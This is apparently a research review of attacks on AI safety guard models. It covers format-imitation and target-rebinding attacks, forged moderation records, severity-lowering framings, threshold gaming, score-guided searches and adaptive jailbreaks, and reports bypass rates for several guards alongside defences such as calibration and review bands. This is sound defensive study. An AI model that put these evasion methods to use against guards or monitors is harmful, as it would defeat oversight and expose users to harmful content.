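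The bypass rate also depended on the items and the decoys. The 75 requests all came from AdvBench, and Kanwat used the same decoy for each. When Kanwat ran the same kind of imitation on 300 flagged items from six public sources, with decoys drawn from a pool, 70.9% bypassed the guard. That figure is probably a better estimate of how the attack would do on varied material. The wording of the operator's policy mattered less than Kanwat had expected. Across eight versions of the policy, the median bypass rate was 99% and the lowest was 87%. An attacker who only guessed at the guard's question could do just as well.

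### Five guards

Kanwat built a benchmark called GuardRebind to see whether other guards shared the weakness. It covers Shieldstral, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and a small version of Llama Guard 3. Each guard judged 600 harmful and 600 harmless items, except gpt-oss-safeguard, which judged 200 of each because Kanwat had to pay for access. Kanwat then attacked the harmful items each guard had flagged with 52 families of imitation. A family is one way of structuring the imitation, and its exact wording can vary.

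| Guard | Harmful items missed without an attack | Bypass rate, best of 52 families | Bypass rate, family fixed in advance | Harmful items still stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 50% | 99% | 72% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 38% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 72% | 100% | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 11% | 93% | 82% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 44% | 100% | 72% | 16% |

The last column is d × (1 − b), using the family fixed in advance. For Qwen3Guard, d is 0.893 and b is 0.817, which gives 16%.

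Kanwat picked the best family for each guard after seeing the results, which favours families that happened to do well on these items. The family that imitates each guard's own format mostly avoids this problem because Kanwat chose it before running the test, although the Qwen3Guard version needed a revision based on separate training items.

Both figures are useful because they suit different attackers. The figure for the family fixed in advance is closer to what someone could achieve after only reading about a guard's format. Someone who can run the same guard privately can also compare families and keep the best one, and this is possible for all five guards because their makers publish the weights.

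The guards also differed in how many kinds of imitation worked. On Llama Guard 3, 44 of the 52 families had a bypass rate above 50%, compared with 8 on Qwen3Guard.

ShieldGemma missed 72% of the harmful items with no attack, so its 100% bypass rate covers only the 168 it had caught. An attacker would usually not need to imitate its format. Qwen3Guard missed far fewer harmful items, but it also flagged 28% of the harmless ones.

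Target rebinding doesn't explain all of these results. With the same imitation, ShieldGemma let through about 84% of its flagged items when the decoy was harmful and 83% when it was harmless. If it had been judging the decoy, the harmful one should have stopped the attack. The imitation seems to have disrupted ShieldGemma's judgement more generally. Instructions alone got 20% of flagged items past ShieldGemma, but no more than 7% past any other guard. Kanwat had predicted no more than 10% for any guard.

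Harmless text with no imitation got 41% of flagged items past Llama Guard 3 and 4% past Shieldstral, so part of Llama Guard 3's bypass rate has nothing to do with format. In an exploratory run on 40 items, imitating one part of Qwen3Guard's task got 5 items past the guard, and imitating the whole task got all 40 past.

The result for gpt-oss-safeguard matters most for guard design. Its policy goes in a part of the prompt that is reserved for the developer and that the content can't enter, and OpenAI trained the model to give that part priority. Kanwat describes this as the design one would choose to prevent such attacks, yet the attack family fixed in advance still got 72% through. The model can still mistake the content for a task, even though the content is kept separate from the policy. This fits what Ye and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b, the model OpenAI trained further to make this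 guard.

Under some attacks, gpt-oss-safeguard returned several verdicts at once. Kanwat counted an item as flagged if any verdict flagged it, which kept the bypass rate at about 3% for two of the attack families. If an operator's software had acted on only one of the verdicts, it could have let about 90% of those attacks through.

Kanwat also tried text that imitated the guard's format on Llama Guard 4, which then passed all 29 requests it had previously flagged. But the text may have worked by breaking the message format of the service that ran the model, rather than by imitating the guard, and Kanwat didn't test the two explanations separately.

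These figures are all bypass rates, so they don't measure how often the main model would have complied. The pre-registered test used only short English texts. Kanwat reported the attack to the vendors of all five guards, but none had replied when the paper came out. Kanwat also released a retrained Shieldstral that resists most of the imitations in the benchmark.

### False records against Jev and other judges

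Li and colleagues compared eight guards, mostly testing whether judges treat false records as real. Kanwat points out that none of their forgeries contains a new task for the judge. Neither study tested Jev with an imitation of a whole task, so Jev's results can't be compared directly with Shieldstral's 100%.

Li and colleagues ran the moderation forgeries on six of the eight systems, because Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 can't answer Jev's list of questions. Five forgeries added false information to the structured input, and three imitated the verdict of an earlier check. None of the eight forgeries got any of the 79 requests Jev had flagged past it. Two instead raised the probability Jev assigned to a jailbreak attempt, by 0.15 and 0.10. Li and colleagues suggest that Jev treats odd structure as a sign of an attack.

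The forged verdicts got between 2% and 9% of flagged requests past the other five judges. Those judges also sometimes change their action when the same request is repeated without an attack, so much of this could be noise.

Li and colleagues give Jev's 0% a confidence interval of 0% to 0%. They calculated it by repeatedly resampling their own results, which can't produce a success when the original sample has none. By the method Kanwat used, 0 out of 79 is compatible with a true bypass rate of up to about 5%.

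The results were quite different for phishing emails, which pose as something trustworthy to trick the reader into giving away money or information. Without an attack, Jev flagged 62 of 100 phishing emails. A forgery that had failed completely on moderation got 19% of those 62 through, and another forgery got 24% through. Using both in the same email got 29% through (18 emails, 95% interval 18% to 40%).

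The same combined forgery got 33% of flagged emails past GPT-6 Astra and 28% past GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 11% past the three GLM models. Prompted judges can therefore be as easy to fool as Jev or much harder, depending on the model.

The content of the false record also seemed to matter. A forged spam check got 10% of flagged emails past Jev and a forged threat rating got 13% past it, compared with 3% to 5% for records that only claimed authority. But some other forged verdicts did no better than the claims of authority. Persuasion did more damage than any forgery in the study. One false sentence about the email's purpose made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing it had caught, though it had no effect on Jev.

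Models doing tasks outside security also differ in how they handle forged approvals. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models approve or deny 130 requests, such as refunds and insurance claims, that the written criteria clearly ruled out. They labelled everything the customer wrote as unverified. A forged approval from a supervisor didn't make most of the models more likely to approve. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, answering without reasoning first, approved fewer requests than it did with a neutral note, and GPT-6.1-Sol approved none. But Seed-2.0-Mini approved 42% when it reasoned before answering, up from about 10% with a neutral note. Without reasoning, it approved about 4%.

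Judges also rely heavily on records when there is no attacker. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if a cited document was still in force. With a correct record of replacements, the judges nearly matched a simple lookup. When the researchers removed entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had from the texts alone. When told that the record was unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges recovered most of their earlier performance but also repeated their earlier false alarms.

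### Clear rules and overall judgements

Li and colleagues think the forgeries failed on moderation because moderation has a clear rule to check. Whether a message asks for something harmful depends on what the message says, and a forged record doesn't change that. Phishing has no single deciding feature, so the judge has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together. A real result from an earlier spam check would be reasonable additional evidence, which may be why a fake one can change the verdict.

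The two tasks also differed in how much a forgery had to lower the judge's probabilities. Under TypeSafe's recipe, a request passes only if all four hazard probabilities are below 0.35, while an email passed if its one probability was below 0.5. A forgery that lowered Jev's highest probability from 0.80 to 0.45 would therefore count as a bypass for an email but not for a request. Some of the gap between 0% and 29% may come from the thresholds and the number of questions, and the study can't separate this from the effect of a clear rule.

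Research on judges that faced no attackers somewhat supports the idea that specific rules help. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), judges checked reports, some of which left out a finding. When they gave only an overall verdict, they passed 75% to 100% of the incomplete reports, depending on the model. Six specific checks written by hand caught every flaw and still passed about 96% of the correct reports.

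Specific checks can also be too strict. One set of model-generated checks passed at most 4.2% of the correct reports. Li and colleagues suspect that Jev's strictness likewise causes its many false alarms, though it also makes its blocks hard to undo.

A clear rule only helps if the judge applies it, and judges don't always do so. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations about health and reversed the criterion for judging each answer, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed in only 17% of cases with the model Gemma and 32% with LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, but badly reversed criteria may still explain some of the failures.

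The models reviewing requests in Yao and colleagues' study had very clear rules, with numbered criteria and a sheet of verified facts. But when they answered without reasoning, a single made-up fact in the customer's note raised the rate of wrong approvals by 6 to 22 percentage points in all four model families. The fact always supplied the one item the request was missing, so a model could apply the rule and still reach the wrong answer. GPT-6.1-Sol, which always reasons before answering, again approved none of the requests.

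Jev's resistance to fixed forgeries also doesn't extend to attacks that adapt to its answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such attacks in *JevAdvBench* to reverse 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions.

The evidence that clear rules protect a guard from format imitation is thin, because Li and colleagues tested their forgeries on only one task with clear rules and one that calls for an overall judgement. The phishing results also come from a single collection of English emails. They suggest trying a second task that calls for an overall judgement. If that task used the same thresholds as moderation, the test could show how much of the difference comes from the rule.

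## What does knowing the threshold give an attacker?

When a vendor publishes a default threshold of 0.7, as ByteChef does, attackers learn that a harmful message scoring 0.69 won't be blocked on its score alone. Adjusting content to score just below the threshold is called threshold gaming. An operator could respond by lowering the threshold, but that also flags more harmless messages, and most products handle far more harmless messages than harmful ones. Knowing the threshold may help attackers less than it seems, because the attacks that worked best in published tests didn't depend on it.

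### How a threshold trades one error for the other

The software flags a message if s ≥ t, where s is the guard's score and t is the threshold. Lowering t can only add messages to the flagged group, so neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate can fall.

Suppose a guard gives five harmful messages scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, and five harmless ones scores of 0.70, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02.

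| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

No threshold separates the two groups completely, because one harmless message scores higher than three of the harmful ones.

An ROC curve shows a guard's trade-off at every threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical one. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the example, the harmful message scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the area is 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

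Moving the threshold moves a guard along its curve, while retraining can change the curve itself. In one of Kanwat's experiments, the original Shieldstral flagged 47% of harmful items and 6% of harmless ones at a threshold of 0.5. A version retrained on correct labels flagged 83% to 85% of the harmful items and 13% to 15% of the harmless ones. Those higher rates alone could mean that the guard was just flagging more of everything, but the area under the curve also rose, from 0.81 to about 0.92, so it had become better at telling harmful items from harmless ones.

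### One million messages

Small false-positive rates matter a great deal when harmful messages are rare. As an example, we can compare two thresholds for the same guard in a hypothetical product that receives one million messages, 100 of them harmful.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harmful messages flagged | 80 | 90 |
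| Harmless messages flagged | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of flagged messages that are harmful | 7.4% | 0.9% |

Lowering the threshold catches ten more harmful messages and flags about 9,000 more harmless ones. Even at the higher threshold, more than nine in ten flagged messages are harmless.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same problem in systems that search a population for a few suspects. Flags stop being reliable once the expected number of false alarms is comparable to the expected number of true targets flagged. Stricter criteria quickly reduce false alarms but also miss a larger share of the targets.

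Computer security teams have had this problem for years. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how such teams silence false alarms, cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were true attacks, which works out to roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were attempts that hadn't compromised anything, and 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason.

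Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of models used as content moderators, calculates the average cost per message as:

R = (1 − π) × F + π × λ × M

Here π is the share of messages that are harmful, F is the false-positive rate, M is the share of harmful messages missed, and λ is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. In the invented case, the lower threshold is better only if λ is above about 900, since it adds 900 false alarms for each extra harmful message it catches. An operator might accept that many false alarms to catch instructions for a weapon, but probably not to catch an insult.

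The formula can favour guards that do badly on a balanced test. One of Hu's models, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54% of harmful items but flagged only 10% of harmless ones. With misses and false alarms weighted equally, the formula ranked it best of the six general-purpose models when at most 5% of messages were harmful.

Lowering the threshold is even less attractive when attackers can write messages that score just below it. Suppose 50 of the 100 harmful messages come from people who have learned to score just below the higher threshold. The guard then catches only 40 messages, 80% of the other 50. Lowering the threshold could initially catch many of the messages that evaded it, but their senders can aim for the new value once they learn it. The operator would still have the 9,000 extra false alarms per million messages.

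### The threshold, the score and the verdict

People who talk about an attacker "knowing the threshold" may have any of these in mind:

- **The threshold's value.** The attacker knows that the software flags at 0.70, but not what a particular message would score.
- **The score of their own message.** The attacker can see that a rewrite lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.80, even though the software flagged both versions.
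- **Only the verdict.** The attacker learns whether the software flagged the message and nothing about how close it came. Both versions above would look like equal failures.

An attacker who sees scores and verdicts can estimate the threshold, because it must lie between the highest score that passes and the lowest that gets flagged. Hiding the threshold therefore achieves little if the product displays its scores.

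*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) points out that many commercial guards return only a verdict. Jev returns probabilities to the developer, who can hide them from users. But the K2 attacker described by Li and colleagues can see these probabilities by testing texts on Jev privately. If the target product uses TypeSafe's recipe unchanged, that attacker can know its guard's categories, output format and thresholds without sending the product any messages.

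### Attacks aimed at the severity score

TypeSafe's recipe turns a review into a block when the severity is 2 or more, so an attacker who knows this threshold could try to make a harmful request look less serious. Li and colleagues tested four framings meant to do this, each of which added text without changing the request itself. Three got at most 8% of flagged requests past any judge, but the fourth was the most effective attack in their moderation tests.

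| Judge | Flagged requests that passed under the framing |
|---|---|
| Jev | 9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 25% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% |

The difference between Jev and the two GPT judges is too large to be due to chance. Jev's 95% interval runs from 3% to 15%, and GPT-6 Astra's runs from 44% to 67%. Jev's interval overlaps those of GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.3, so the study doesn't show that Jev resists this framing better than they do.

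Li and colleagues say some of the passes may be correct, because the framing narrowed what the message asked the chatbot to write, and an answer to that narrower request might do little harm. They suggest that the prompted judges scored the answer the message asked for, while Jev scored the harmful request inside it. Either could be a sensible way to apply the policy. The danger depends on whether the chatbot would also answer the original request, and the study recorded only the judges' decisions. The 56% is therefore an upper limit on GPT-6 Astra's mistakes under this framing.

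Li and colleagues designed the framing to lower severity, but lower severity alone can only turn a block into a review. To produce a pass, the framing must also have brought every hazard probability below 0.35.

The attack also didn't use the exact thresholds. Li and colleagues added the same text to every request, regardless of the request's earlier score, and used that text with every judge. Knowing that a judge rates severity may help someone think of such a framing, but knowing that the threshold is 2 wouldn't have changed the text.

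Jev's advantage may be fragile, however. Li and colleagues split the added text into two parts and tested each alone. One part lowered the prompted judges' average severity by 1.20 to 1.41 points and got 32% to 57% of flagged requests past them. It got none past Jev, but it lowered Jev's average severity from 2.53 to 2.23, only 0.23 points above the threshold. Li and colleagues warn that a slightly stronger text or a slightly different threshold could remove the protection. That may overstate the danger of a pass, since a request with a severity below 2 still goes to review if its hazard probabilities stay high. But Jev's 9% comes from only one text and one set of thresholds.

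### Does seeing the score help?

Li and colleagues tested score feedback with a small automated search that changed a message and used the judge's response to decide which changes to keep. For each judge, they chose the 50 blocked requests closest to the block threshold and allowed at most eight queries per request.

One version of the search saw only the action, such as block or review. Another saw the probability that the request was harmful. A further version saw a margin, which combines the judge's answers with the thresholds in the recipe:

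m = max(h − 0.70, v − 2)

Here h is the highest hazard probability and v is the severity. A request with h = 0.75 and v = 2.6 has a margin of 0.6, because it exceeds the severity threshold by more than it exceeds the probability threshold.

| What the search saw | Successes on Jev | Successes on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The action only | 4 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| The harmful-request probability | 5 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
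| The margin | 3 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

Giving the search the probability didn't noticeably raise its success rate, and adding the thresholds didn't either. The margin version comes closest in the study to testing an attacker who knows both the thresholds and the scores. On GPT-6 Astra, the search given only the action did best, though the differences could all be due to chance.

Seeing the probability reduced the median number of queries in a successful search on Jev from six to four. That difference matters little when 50 searches cost about five cents, but it could matter more if an operator limits how many attempts a user gets.

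These tests are too small to rule out a real benefit from seeing scores. Five successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 21%, and four successes with a rate of 3% to 19%. Seeing scores could double an attacker's chances, and a test of this size might not show it. The search that saw only the action could tell a block from a review, which a user of a real product might not be able to do. Most of the text available to the search came from attacks that already worked on language-model judges, so that text may have suited GPT-6 Astra better than Jev.

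Precise feedback may also have helped so little because few of the requests were borderline. Of the 79 requests that Jev flagged, only 5 were within 0.2 of the block threshold by the margin measure, and most had the highest severity level. Even among the 50 closest requests, at least 45 were therefore more than 0.2 away. Threshold gaming should work best on borderline messages, which are rare in a collection of plainly harmful requests. Messages from real users who argue with a guard over dating advice or medical questions may be much closer to the threshold.

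Kanwat found a far bigger difference between two kinds of search, but it isn't a clean test of scores either. Against a version of Shieldstral trained to resist format imitation, a search guided by the score got 47 of 50 harmful items through, while a search through a fixed set of forms got only 4 through. But every success of the score-guided search used text that the fixed search didn't have, so the text may explain some or all of the difference. The score-guided search could also make up to 300 calls for each item, compared with eight queries in Li and colleagues' test. Scores may well help more in a long search, where small improvements can add up, but neither study isolates that effect.

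### When the score collapses

Some attacks lower a score so far that the threshold hardly matters. In Kanwat's pre-registered test on Shieldstral, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would have stopped only 12 of the 75 attacked requests. The other 63 (84%) would still have passed, and more harmless messages would have been flagged.

The operator would have needed a threshold of about 0.016 to stop half of the attacked requests. A guard that flags everything it rates as more than 1.6% likely to be harmful would probably be unusable in most products.

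The attacker didn't need to know the threshold, because Shieldstral was mostly scoring the harmless decoy. Lowering the threshold can help against content that the guard still scores as somewhat harmful, but it can't help much when the guard is scoring the wrong text.

### What a score of 0.8 means

A threshold of 0.8 requires 80% certainty only if the guard's scores are calibrated. TypeSafe trains Jev's scores to be calibrated, but many guards' scores aren't. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping verdicts by the guard's confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

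Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and 0 points, so the calibration error is their average, 7.5 points, or 0.075.

A guard can rank messages well and still be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average calibration error of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.0875 for the paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, although Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking harmful content above harmless content. Qwen3Guard also made more errors with over 90% confidence, which a check on low-confidence verdicts would miss.

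All six general-purpose models in Hu's comparison were overconfident, with calibration errors between 0.126 and 0.368. Temperature scaling reduced these errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It converts the score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides that by a number T, and converts the result back to a probability. With T = 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.70 becomes 0.57. The best values of T for the six models ranged from 2.7 to 9.

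Temperature scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged and keeps scores above 0.5 above 0.5, so decisions at a threshold of 0.5 don't change. Decisions at any other threshold do change unless the operator converts the threshold as well. With T = 3, an operator who kept a threshold of 0.70 would stop flagging messages that had scored between 0.70 and 0.93 before the correction. Two products with the same published threshold can therefore differ in how strict their guards are.

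Calibration also depends on how common harmful content is. Lek and colleagues' guard compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text. The ratio of the two likelihoods shows how far the text should shift the odds:

odds that the message is harmful = likelihood ratio × odds before reading it

If half of all messages are harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 1, and a likelihood ratio of 4 gives a score of 0.8. In the example with one million messages, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, and the same ratio gives a probability of only about 0.04%. A score that was well calibrated on a balanced test set would greatly overstate the probability of harm in that product, even if the messages were otherwise similar.

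Lek and colleagues tested with a threshold of 0.5, partly because developers often don't know what share of real messages will be harmful. If a guard had the exact likelihoods, a threshold on their ratio would give the highest possible detection rate for any chosen false-positive rate. Real guards only estimate the likelihoods, so they don't have this guarantee.

An attack can break a guard model's calibration. Kanwat's requests were all harmful, but under attack most of them scored close to zero. An operator could measure excellent calibration over a month of normal use and still not know what a low score means on a message written to get one.

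Even without an attack, a guard's threshold can stop giving the false-positive rate the operator chose it for. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that read a chatbot model's internal activity to detect harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the chatbot's model without changing the probe or threshold. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one.

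In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 141,000 extra false alarms per million harmless messages. The area under the ROC curve changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases, so a check of ranking alone would have missed the problem. An attacker who learned the threshold before such an update would still have the right number, but the same message might now get a different score.

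Operators can repair this by scoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model and choosing a new threshold from the results. In the nine comparisons from the study's first phase, the new threshold returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts then need protection, because when Shire and Kim planted harmful prompts in 1% of a 1,000-prompt set, the new threshold was so high that the probe flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

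### When a review band helps

In the case of one million messages, an operator could use both thresholds instead of choosing one. The software would block messages that score above the higher threshold and send those that score between the two to a human. This middle range is a review band, like the one from 0.35 to 0.70 in TypeSafe's recipe.

| Action | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
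| Block | 80 | about 1,000 |
| Review | 10 | about 9,000 |
| Pass | 10 | about 989,900 |

The review band avoids automatically blocking 9,000 harmless messages, but reviewers have to read about 9,010 messages to find ten harmful ones. At one minute each, that takes about 150 hours. If the same 100 harmful messages arrived among 10,000 in total, reviewers would read about 99 messages, ten of them harmful. A review band is therefore more practical when harmful messages are fairly common or the total volume is small.

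Knowing the threshold also helps an attacker more if the guard's mistakes are concentrated among the messages it is unsure about. Hu tested for this by removing the least-confident half of each model's verdicts, as if humans had taken them over. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate fell from 17.3% on all verdicts to 8.4% on the remaining half, so the removed half contained about three quarters of the errors. For OLMo-2-7B, the error rate on the remaining half was still 24.7%, and the removed half contained only about 62% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected from a random half.

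OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that human review will remove most of a model's errors. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because the model remains least confident about the same messages.

If a guard doesn't report its confidence, an operator can train a second model to predict how likely each verdict is to be correct, and accept only the verdicts that score high enough. Faulkner and colleagues did this for three guards and tested the predictions on collections of messages that the second model hadn't seen in training. To keep errors among the accepted verdicts at or below 10%, the best version of the second model for each guard could accept only 24% to 36% of verdicts. A human or a stronger model would need to judge the rest.

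The predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated on the new messages, with an error of about 0.21 at best, but they were still useful for ranking the guards' mistakes. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise operators to choose the review cutoff from measured error rates instead of treating the probabilities as accurate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a similar model for content moderation that also considers operational constraints in deciding which cases to send to people.

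A confidence check can also catch messages that an attack has moved all the way to a pass. Jev's confidence in its severity score was below 0.7 for all seven requests that passed under Li and colleagues' most effective severity framing, so a rule sending every verdict below that level to a human would have caught them. Confidence stayed at 0.7 or higher for only one of the 12 requests that moved just from block to review.

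This is encouraging, but it rests on only seven messages. Although all seven escapes had low confidence, as many as a third of such escapes could still have high confidence. The rule would also give reviewers more work, and how much more depends on how often ordinary messages get low-confidence verdicts. Li and colleagues could run this check only on Jev, because the other judges don't compute their own confidence.

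The same kind of rule would have done little against Kanwat's attack on Shieldstral. A review band starting at 0.1 could have caught at most 16% of the attacked requests, because most of the wrong verdicts looked very confident. A message that gets a confident wrong verdict never reaches a reviewer, so review bands help only against attacks that produce uncertain verdicts, as threshold gaming and the severity framing can.

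An attacker who knows about a review band may also try to fill it with harmless messages. Li and colleagues tested text that made harmless requests look suspicious, and the share of harmless requests that the three GLM judges did not pass rose from 9–12% to 19–31%. The share did not clearly change for Jev or the GPT judges. On a service with 10,000 harmless messages a day, a rise from 10% to 25% would add 1,500 cases a day, most of which might go to the reviewers who look for harmful messages.

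## How do guards do against attacks fitted to them?

Guards usually catch a far smaller share of attacks designed to evade them than of general attacks. In one test from October 2026, Llama Guard 3 flagged every harmful prompt under a general attack but only 1 in 50 under an attack aimed at it. Part of such a drop may come from what the attacker knows about the guard. But attackers in adaptive tests usually also get more attempts, see how the guard responds, and write text that its developers have never seen. Each of these can reduce how many attacks a guard catches, even if the attacker knows nothing about its design.

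### A general attack and one aimed at the guard

In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared four guard models with LADE, their own guard, which needs no separate model. LADE checks the probabilities that the chatbot's model gives to the possible first tokens of its reply, and blocks the request if they closely resemble the pattern that known harmful requests produce.

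The general attack searched for extra text that would make the chatbot's model start to comply, without accounting for any guard. The fitted attack also tried to change the score of the particular guard in front of the model. For LADE, the attacker knew every component, including the threshold, like Carlini and Wagner's perfect-knowledge attacker.

| Guard | Flagged under the general attack | Flagged under the fitted attack |
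|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

The fitted attack used 50 harmful prompts, so Llama Guard 3's 2% is one prompt. Some of the general-attack figures must come from a larger set, because 99.7% is impossible with 50 prompts, though it matches 299 out of 300. The drops are much too large to be explained by this difference in set size.

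The table shows only whether the guard flagged the prompt. A prompt that got past Llama Guard 4 may still have failed to get a harmful answer, since the attack was meant to do both and could have done only one.

LADE did best, catching 24 of the 50 prompts (48%). Lee and colleagues think this is because the attacker has to change the model's first-token probabilities and still get a harmful answer from the same model, whereas a separate guard can be fooled more independently. This is plausible, but they designed both LADE and the attack on it. They also found that the result depends heavily on the attack. They added examples of successful evasions to LADE, then ran a new attack against the expanded version. The original LADE caught only 24% under this stronger attack. They describe LADE as "not fully robust".

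### Automated search and 500 people

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences of several kinds, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For one of them, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the rate had been 2% on a fixed benchmark. An automated search for attacks raised it to 96%.

Four of the 12 were detectors, which check text for jailbreaks or for instructions planted to take over an AI agent. One is Google's proprietary Model Armor, and the other three are small trained classifiers.

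| Detector | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Protect AI | over 90% |
| PromptGuard | over 90% |
| Model Armor | over 90% |
| PIGuard | 71% |

These figures measure the whole system, because a planted text succeeded only if it got past the detector and made the model behind it do what the attacker wanted. The detectors therefore let a working text through in at least that share of cases. The figures aren't bypass rates, because they don't start from items the detector is known to flag.

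The search also had advantages that many real attackers would lack. After each attempt, it received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. It could make many attempts and needed only one to work. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

Many of the successful attack texts weren't obviously harmful and showed no clear sign of trying to override the user's instructions. Nasr and colleagues argue that the detectors couldn't flag such texts without also flagging many more harmless ones. If so, lowering the threshold wouldn't fix the problem.

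More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. They produced 123 successful injections against the detectors even in the strictest setting. On a subset of scenarios that both the people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the people 100%.

The 100% is the group's combined success rate, since a scenario counted as broken if anyone broke it. One person would probably break far fewer, but an operator with many users faces something closer to the group.

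### New prompts that nobody fitted to a guard

A guard may miss an attack just because the attack is new. Prompts from public jailbreak collections can end up in a guard's training data, deliberately or by accident, and the guard may then do better on those prompts than on others.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compared ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. Every guard received the same new prompts, one attempt each, so the drop was not caused by fitting prompts to a particular guard, feedback or repeated attempts.

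Accuracy is a misleading measure here, however, because it also counts harmless prompts. By the study's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guard that rarely flags anything gets most harmless prompts right, so its accuracy would fall on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts in both. Readers can also use the totals to work out each guard's detection rate to within a few points.

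| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Detection rate, public prompts | Detection rate, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy was 26 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Nearly all of its apparent decline comes from the two sets having different shares of harmless prompts. Granite-Guardian also caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets.

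Qwen3Guard did worse on the new prompts than on the public ones, by more than 50 points. It may have learned the public prompts too well, but the new prompts were also harder. The study's author wrote them, often presenting a harmful request as ordinary business or research, while many public prompts are openly harmful. Testing the effect of novelty alone would require new prompts that are as openly harmful as the public ones.

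Even so, Qwen3Guard lost more than half of its detection rate on new text, without any attacker having studied it. When a fitted attack also uses new text, some of its success may come from the text being new.

### Ten attempts instead of one

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured how much of an adaptive attacker's advantage comes from trying again. They protected two small chatbot models with simple defences, such as a reminder to refuse harmful requests. Their strongest defence added safety instructions to the prompt, then had the model check its own answer for harm before release. This check does a guard's job, although nobody trained the model specifically for it.

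The fixed test used one prepared prompt for each of 300 harmful requests. In the adaptive test, another language model wrote the attacks. It had up to ten attempts at each request and could read the reply before trying again, but it wasn't told which defence it faced.

For 100 of the requests, Bayoumi and colleagues also ran the adaptive test with the replies hidden, so the attacker learned only that an attempt had failed. These are the numbers of requests that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two chatbot models:

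| Test | No defence | Two-layer defence |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 33 of 100 | 11 of 100 |
| Ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Ten attempts, replies visible | 72 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

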